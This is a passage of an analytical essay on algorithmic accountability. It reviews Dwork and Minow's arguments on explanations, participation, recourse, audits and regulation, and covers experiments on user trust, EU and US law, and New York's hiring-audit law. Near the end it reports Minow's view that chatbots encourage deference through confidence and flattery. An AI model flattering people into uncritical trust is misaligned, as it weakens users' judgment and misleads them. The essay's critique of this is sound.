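Explanations may also make a system look better than it is. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each answer. They had deliberately corrupted the program so that, for example, it treated "hardware" as a history word. It was right 80 percent of the time in each of three rounds, but 144 online workers, and then 94 computing students in a repeat of the experiment, thought it had become more accurate by the last round. The researchers excluded the few people who had trouble recognizing individual errors. Everyone in both experiments saw the highlighted words, so it's unclear whether the words caused this. Participants may simply have got used to how the program sorted passages.

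Explanations can also frustrate people who can't act on them. *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) reports two controlled experiments, one with a better model and one with a worse one. Explanations frustrated users of the worse model when they had no way to give feedback. Users also expected the model to be corrected, whether or not they had given feedback.

### What could count as a useable explanation

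Despite their doubts about disclosure, Dwork and Minow call for "useable explanations" at the end of the essay. They don't define the phrase, but an endnote refers to the Alan Turing Institute's Project ExplAIn, which distinguishes six types of explanation. One type covers who developed and manages a system and whom to contact for a human review. It requires no mathematics and may be the most useful type for someone with an urgent problem.

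Another option is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. The lender that refuses everyone with less than a 0.9 chance of repaying might have an applicant who scores 0.85 after two missed payments. It can run the predictor again with the missed payments set to zero. If the score rises to 0.92, the lender can tell her that it would have approved the loan had she missed no payments. Nobody has to work out what $h$ means. She can check whether the record is right, and she knows something that might help next time. So even if Dwork and Minow are right about a model's internal features, explanations in terms of the original facts are still possible, provided those facts have a meaning.

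Counterfactuals have limits too. A higher income might also have raised her score above 0.9, and the lender chooses which change to mention. More seriously, an accurate explanation of one decision can hide a pattern across many. The shop in the earlier example gives discounts to people who buy free weights and men's shirts. If it tells a woman that she would have received the discount had she bought free weights, she understands the decision. But she can't tell that the rule routinely excludes women without data on other customers.

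### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law has moved toward explanations of this kind. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so a person may learn little from the score alone. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's highest court what the company must do.

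According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on February 27, 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand from the description which of her personal data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

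The court agrees with Dwork and Minow that disclosing an algorithm has limited value, but it is more hopeful about what a company can explain. The ruling also gives companies a reason to use simpler models, because a lender that cannot say how it used someone's data may struggle to comply.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on AI in most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and education, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by machine.

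It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk to December 2, 2027. The amendments didn't change Article 86, so a person may already have a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, even though the rules for identifying those systems don't apply yet.

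The same delay covers the duty to inform people when an organization uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists this duty as Article 26(11). The duty matters because, as Dwork and Minow point out, even the chance to appeal to a human is insufficient for people who don't know that a score exists. Those people won't ask for an explanation of the score either.

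Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, could change too. The European Commission proposed to amend it in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi 2026). According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change.

### What a voice does for people

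EU law does less to give people a say. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, note that experts identify and rank the risks of AI systems with no legal requirement to consult the affected communities. Dwork and Minow likewise write that consumers, defendants, parents and social media users have few if any roles in questioning the algorithms that affect them.

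Dwork and Minow base their hopes for participation on the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler, who has found that people judge courts and police by how fairly officials treat them as well as by whether they win. People who get to tell their side of the story tend to see the proceedings as fairer and are more willing to accept the result, even when they lose. Dwork and Minow add that participation makes people feel valued, heard and respected, whether or not it influences the outcome.

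In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people need influence over a decision to think the procedure fair. An experimenter set students a work goal. Students who could comment before the experimenter decided thought the procedure fairest. But those who could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought it fairer than did those who could not comment at all.

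A company could hold consultations, ignore the results and still gain trust it has not earned. People can notice when this happens, which provides some protection. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, cite earlier research in which people trusted a team leader more if the leader considered their input, but less if the leader ignored it.

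### The face-detector experiments

Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust software more if it improved after they had corrected it. Dwork and Minow cite the experiment because its results differed from this expectation. The researchers showed 153 online workers 90 images in three rounds, with boxes around what they said an AI system had identified as human faces. They had actually drawn the boxes by hand and planted errors in 18 images. One group only marked each image as right or wrong. The other also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. They added a 45-second pause to make this believable. The system's apparent accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent for some participants in each group, fell from 90 to 70 percent for others, and stayed at 80 percent for the rest.

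Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably." Those who had corrected errors trusted the system less ($F(1,147)=7.61$, $p<0.01$), whether or not it had seemed to improve. If correcting errors made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than 1 percent of the time. Correcting errors accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust scores (effect size 0.049). This group also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy.

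Dwork and Minow suggest that taking part may have made people trust the system less because it showed them how inaccurate the system was. This doesn't fit the experiment well, because both groups saw the same number of errors and the researchers excluded anyone who failed to recognize at least three quarters of them. Honeycutt and colleagues propose instead that the time and effort of fixing an error make it more memorable, though they did not test anyone's memory. They add that participants may have found the work a nuisance.

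Whether the resulting distrust is warranted depends on which explanation is correct. If participation reveals errors that people would otherwise have missed, they should trust the system less, but if it only makes familiar errors easier to remember, they will underrate the system.

Another weakness of the 2020 design was that only the people who corrected boxes believed that the system was learning from them. In the first of three experiments in their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues separated correcting boxes from believing that the system was learning. They compared four groups, 107 people in all, and kept the accuracy at 80 percent. They reused data from 2020 for two of the groups, so this was only partly a new test.

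They write in the abstract that giving feedback lowered trust in the image task. But in their results for this experiment, neither correcting boxes nor believing that the system was learning had a significant effect on trust. The difference in estimated accuracy also fell just short of significance. People who corrected boxes perceived more deterioration in the system than the others did, but this difference was only just significant ($F(1,103)=3.95$, $p<0.05$). These results don't refute the 2020 finding, because even if the true effect on trust were as large as it appeared then, an experiment with 107 people would detect it only about two times in three. Still, the evidence that correcting errors lowers trust is now weaker than it was when Dwork and Minow wrote.

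The other two experiments used the program that sorted textbook passages. Some participants gave no feedback that they thought the program would use, some corrected its choice of subject, and some also edited its list of important words. Trust did not differ significantly among these groups, either for the 144 workers ($p=0.431$) or for the 94 students ($p=0.226$). Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, so people felt they were shaping the program rather than correcting its mistakes. They acknowledge that the image and text tasks also differed in other ways, including the explanations. But whether a passage comes from a history textbook is a matter of fact, so people who corrected the subject were fixing plain mistakes, and they showed no significant loss of trust either. Perhaps it matters more that choosing a subject takes less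 effort than redrawing boxes.

Even if the 2020 result is right, it is weak evidence about giving defendants or parents a say. The workers had nothing at stake, since the faces belonged to strangers and a wrong box hurt nobody. They had to give feedback on every image, while a parent can choose when to speak. A parent facing a child-protection investigation also knows things about her family that are not in the file, and she would be telling them to an official who can act on them. The workers could only add what anyone could see in the picture. They were asked whether the system was reliable, as good as a competent person and easy to follow, but not whether they felt that an authority had treated them fairly, which is the subject of Tyler's research.

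## Recourse, independent audits and regulation

Dwork and Minow end their essay with proposals to give some power to people affected by algorithms. A parent gains little from telling an official what is missing from her file if the official can't change the decision. Dwork and Minow want those affected to help decide what organizations use algorithms for, which data and features go into training, what counts as a good prediction and how complaints work. They also want people to have recourse, meaning ways to challenge a decision and get a mistake corrected, and want spending on it to match the risk of error and bias. They think independent experts should get the access they need to audit systems, and companies should compete for trust while outside monitors rate them, and help develop industry standards. They also call for government regulation but don't say what the rules should be.

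Involving people early can prevent mistakes that no later appeal could fix. If a county's risk score treats calls to child protective services as a sign of danger, a parent who appeals her score can show at most that the county miscounted the calls. Parents consulted while the score was being designed could have objected to counting calls at all.

### Lessons from hospitals and X-rays

Dwork and Minow use hospital accreditation as their model for outside review. Reviewers from an accreditation board compare what the staff do with written standards, and they can withhold approval. A patient who knows nothing about infection control can then rely on people who do. In the United States, a hospital that passes an approved board's review can generally bill Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, without a separate routine inspection by the government. Hospitals therefore have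 a financial reason to seek accreditation even if no patient asks about it. Few companies that sell scoring software have a comparable reason to seek approval.

Dwork and Minow use X-rays as an example of regulation creating trust. People feared X-rays and demanded rules, and most came to trust the technology once there were trained operators and standards that took account of health effects. The history fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since X-rays were also useful and people might have got used to them anyway. X-rays were also easier to regulate than AI, because regulators could measure a dose of radiation with an instrument and set a limit, whereas people disagree about which statistic measures unfairness. Regulation also ended some uses altogether, such as X-raying children's feet in shoe shops.

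People must also be able to trust the monitors. Facebook's oversight board, which Dwork and Minow discuss elsewhere in the essay, shows how hard this can be. Under pressure, Facebook set up the board to review decisions about removing posts. According to Dwork and Minow, Facebook also chose which cases went to the board, a minute fraction of the total. They warn too that regulators can feed public fear by exaggerating risks, and that the chance to appeal doesn't help people who don't know that a score exists.

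### What recourse costs

Dwork and Minow write that designers "are scaling irresponsibly" if they claim that recourse is too expensive or too difficult for a system that judges so many people.

Suppose a company makes a million decisions a year and gets 2 percent of them wrong, always to the person's disadvantage. That makes 20,000 errors. Only one in ten of the people affected knows that she can appeal, half of those who know do so, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the errors they see. The number of corrected errors is then

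$$20{,}000\times0.1\times0.5\times0.8=800.$$

The other 19,200 errors remain uncorrected. Because the company has reversed only 800 decisions in a million, it may conclude that its error rate is 0.08 percent, when the real rate is 25 times as high. If it explained the score and the appeal clearly enough that nine in ten people knew about them, it would correct 7,200 errors, even if its reviewers got no better at finding them.

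Reviewing more appeals costs more, and many appeals will come from people whose cases were decided correctly. Suppose a company makes one million decisions, 50,000 people appeal in total, and each review costs $50. The reviews cost $2.5 million, or $2.50 per decision. If the company grows to ten million decisions and the same share of people appeal, it pays $25 million, still $2.50 per decision. Growth alone doesn't make recourse less affordable, as long as each decision brings in about as much money as before.

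Whether $2.50 is too much depends on the stakes. If each wrong refusal costs someone $1,000, correcting 7,200 of them is worth $7.2 million to those people, nearly three times the cost of the reviews. But the company pays for the reviews and other people get most of the benefit, so it may call recourse too expensive even when the reviews are worth the money. Dwork and Minow object to this when they write that the risks are otherwise "entirely shifted" to the people whom these systems judge. The charge of irresponsibility is fair against a lender or a benefits agency, but not against a service that recommends songs. An error there might cost a listener 10 cents, so 7,200 corrections would be worth $720, which does not justify spending $2.5 million on reviews.

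The 80 percent is the most doubtful number in the example, because recourse works much better for false records than for wrong predictions. A reviewer can discover that a missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. But if the record is right and only the prediction is wrong, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can show that the applicant would have repaid. Dwork and Minow say that AI must be part of the answer. Automated checks could find some of the false records with little effort, but rerunning the same predictor on the same file will only produce the same score.

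### Who can demand a human review

In the EU, the right to an appeal depends largely on whether a human made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company make a fully automated decision in some cases, for instance when the person has explicitly consented. That person can then demand human review, give their own view and contest the result. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit agency even when another company sends the refusal. The amendment the European Commission proposed in 2025 mainly concerned when companies may make fully automated decisions, not the right to human review.

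The AI Act adds only limited recourse. It requires organizations to let a person oversee a high-risk system and override it, but that person works for the organization. The EU has postponed this requirement and the other rules for the high-risk uses discussed earlier to December 2027. Anyone who thinks an organization has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives them no right to a new decision in their own case.

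Colorado's legislature went further in Senate Bill 24-205, its 2024 law on AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law required a company that turned someone down to give its main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators moved the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, which left them another session to change it. The 2024 text is therefore useful as an example of a right of appeal, but it may not describe what people in Colorado can demand now.

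### New York's audit law

Appeals deal with one case at a time, so they can miss discrimination that is visible only across many cases. Audits can find it. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. An employer that uses certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates may ask to be assessed another way, but the employer usually doesn't have to agree. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

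The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is $0.38/0.50=0.76$. By an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate an employer for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.76 and keep using the tool. The required comparison also doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose at random from a large pool of applicants would score close to 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

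For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two that describe their hiring differently could use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Some of the 373 may have used no such software at all. The study's term "null compliance" means that outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer has broken the law.

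Employers also have a reason not to post a bad audit, because it could help someone sue for discrimination. Such a case can cost far more than the fines, which for a single violation would come to at most $547,500 a year. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may not have posted them.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about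 hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP.

The misrouted calls matter because DCWP relied on complaints. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that people can report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. To do so, they have to know that the employer used such a tool. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints at the time of its publication. Like the 800 reversals in the invented case, the lack of known complaints is poor evidence that little was going wrong.

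DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from another law firm, WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive agency under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

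Dwork and Minow wanted audits by independent experts with access to critical information. In New York, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and typically neither has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. The record of New York's law is therefore only weak evidence against the audits Dwork and Minow wanted. It is stronger evidence that an audit requirement achieves little when companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks.

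### Competing for trust

Outside ratings would let buyers compare products before relying on one. If an independent tester published the error rates of five credit-scoring programs, for example, a bank could use them to choose a program, and the vendors with high error rates would have a commercial reason to improve.

Competition for trust works only for people who can choose. Courts choose the risk-assessment tools used on defendants, agencies choose those used on benefits claimants, and employers buy hiring software that applicants can seldom identify. An employer may well prefer a tool that rejects people quickly and cheaply to one that treats them more fairly, since it will never meet most of those it rejects. Vendors that compete for the employer's trust may therefore get worse at serving applicants.

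Local Law 144 was partly meant to give applicants a choice. In principle, someone who reads a bad audit can apply elsewhere, and employers will want fairer tools to attract candidates. But with 18 audits among 391 employers, applicants have almost nothing to compare, and many need a job badly enough to apply anyway.

Customers care somewhat about the people they judge, because employers fear discrimination suits and public officials fear scandals. But these pressures come from law and politics more than from competition, so the natural reply to the objection is regulation. Dwork and Minow's essay is weak here because it doesn't say which companies a regulator should cover, what the regulator should be able to inspect or when it should ban a system. New York's experience suggests part of an answer, which is that companies should not decide whether a rule covers them, inspectors should not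 have to wait for complaints, and the results should be published in one place.

### Courts as protection for minorities

Legislatures may also neglect people who have little political power. For this reason, Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, turns to the courts in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published in the same issue of *Daedalus*. She starts from a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Carolene Products*. The footnote suggested that judges should normally defer to legislatures on economic matters but look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", whom prejudice may shut out of politics. The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory of judicial review on this idea in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), arguing that courts should step in when the political process fails to represent people.

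Katyal sees a similar failure when developers train an algorithm on data that omits a minority or reflects past discrimination. The algorithm then repeats those flaws in new decisions, and the people it harms had no part in its design. Katyal wants judges to review such systems or, where existing law makes it too hard to sue, wants independent bodies that work somewhat like courts to review them.

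Two of Katyal's cases show that courts can scrutinize algorithmic decisions. West Virginia's Medicaid program cut a disabled woman's support from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court found that the contractor had given no "ascertainable standards" or individual reasons, which created an unacceptable risk of error. In Houston, teachers challenged secret software that scored their performance. Experts who saw the source code concluded that the teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. The court took the due process complaint seriously, and the case settled a few months later.

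Both cases involved public bodies, which must give people due process under the US Constitution. Private employers and lenders have no such constitutional duty, and Katyal acknowledges that private companies often escape obligations that bind the government. The approach is therefore more promising for defendants and benefits claimants than for job applicants. It also depends on someone noticing the harm and suing. The woman in West Virginia could see that her support had shrunk, but a job applicant whom a program ranks low may never learn that it ranked her.

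Katyal's example of independent review is less convincing. She compares the "controller", which must assess risky data processing under the GDPR, to a judge. But the controller is the organization that decides why and how to process the data, so a bank that scores its own customers would be assessing its own system.

### Minow's turn to resistance

By the time she lectured at McGill University in October 2025, Minow was worried about too much trust as well as too little. In the published lecture, *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, Minow (2026) argues that chatbots encourage deference through speed, confidence and flattery, while authoritarian leaders encourage it through fear and propaganda. In her view, both trends isolate people, weaken their judgment and deepen their distrust of one another. The lecture is about how people can remain able to refuse trust, whereas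 the 2022 essay was about how institutions could earn it.

Some of Minow's advice is for individuals, such as asking a chatbot to say when it doesn't know something, checking its sources and rationing its use. She calls these "retail, not wholesale approaches" and doubts that they will change the course of AI. She puts more hope in boycotts, social movements and pressure from business customers. She says groups should demand easy ways to opt out of AI tools, disclosure of AI's role in services and decisions, and ways for communities to object when a government proposes to adopt a tool. She also suggests that students and faculty grade AI companies on ethics and responsiveness to human needs, which would extend the essay's idea of outside ratings.

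Minow also argues that people should build better tools. Universities and foundations could develop ones that help people create, work together and deliberate about policy. She notes that ten American foundations have committed $500 million to such aims, while Microsoft alone invested more than $10 billion in AI in 2024. She still supports regulation, but expects it to come from places such as California and Canada, not from the US federal government.

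Opt-outs and boycotts have the same limitation as competition for trust, because a defendant can't boycott a court. Giving communities a say before a government adopts a tool suits people in that position much better, and it revives the essay's proposal to involve communities early. Minow also addresses why a government would regulate if nobody forces it to, which the essay did not. She quotes the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, "Power concedes nothing without a demand," and cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that nonviolent mass protests succeed twice as often as armed conflicts. That research concerned the overthrow of governments, though, and mass protest works better for causes with many supporters, which the minorities Katyal wants courts to protect often lack.
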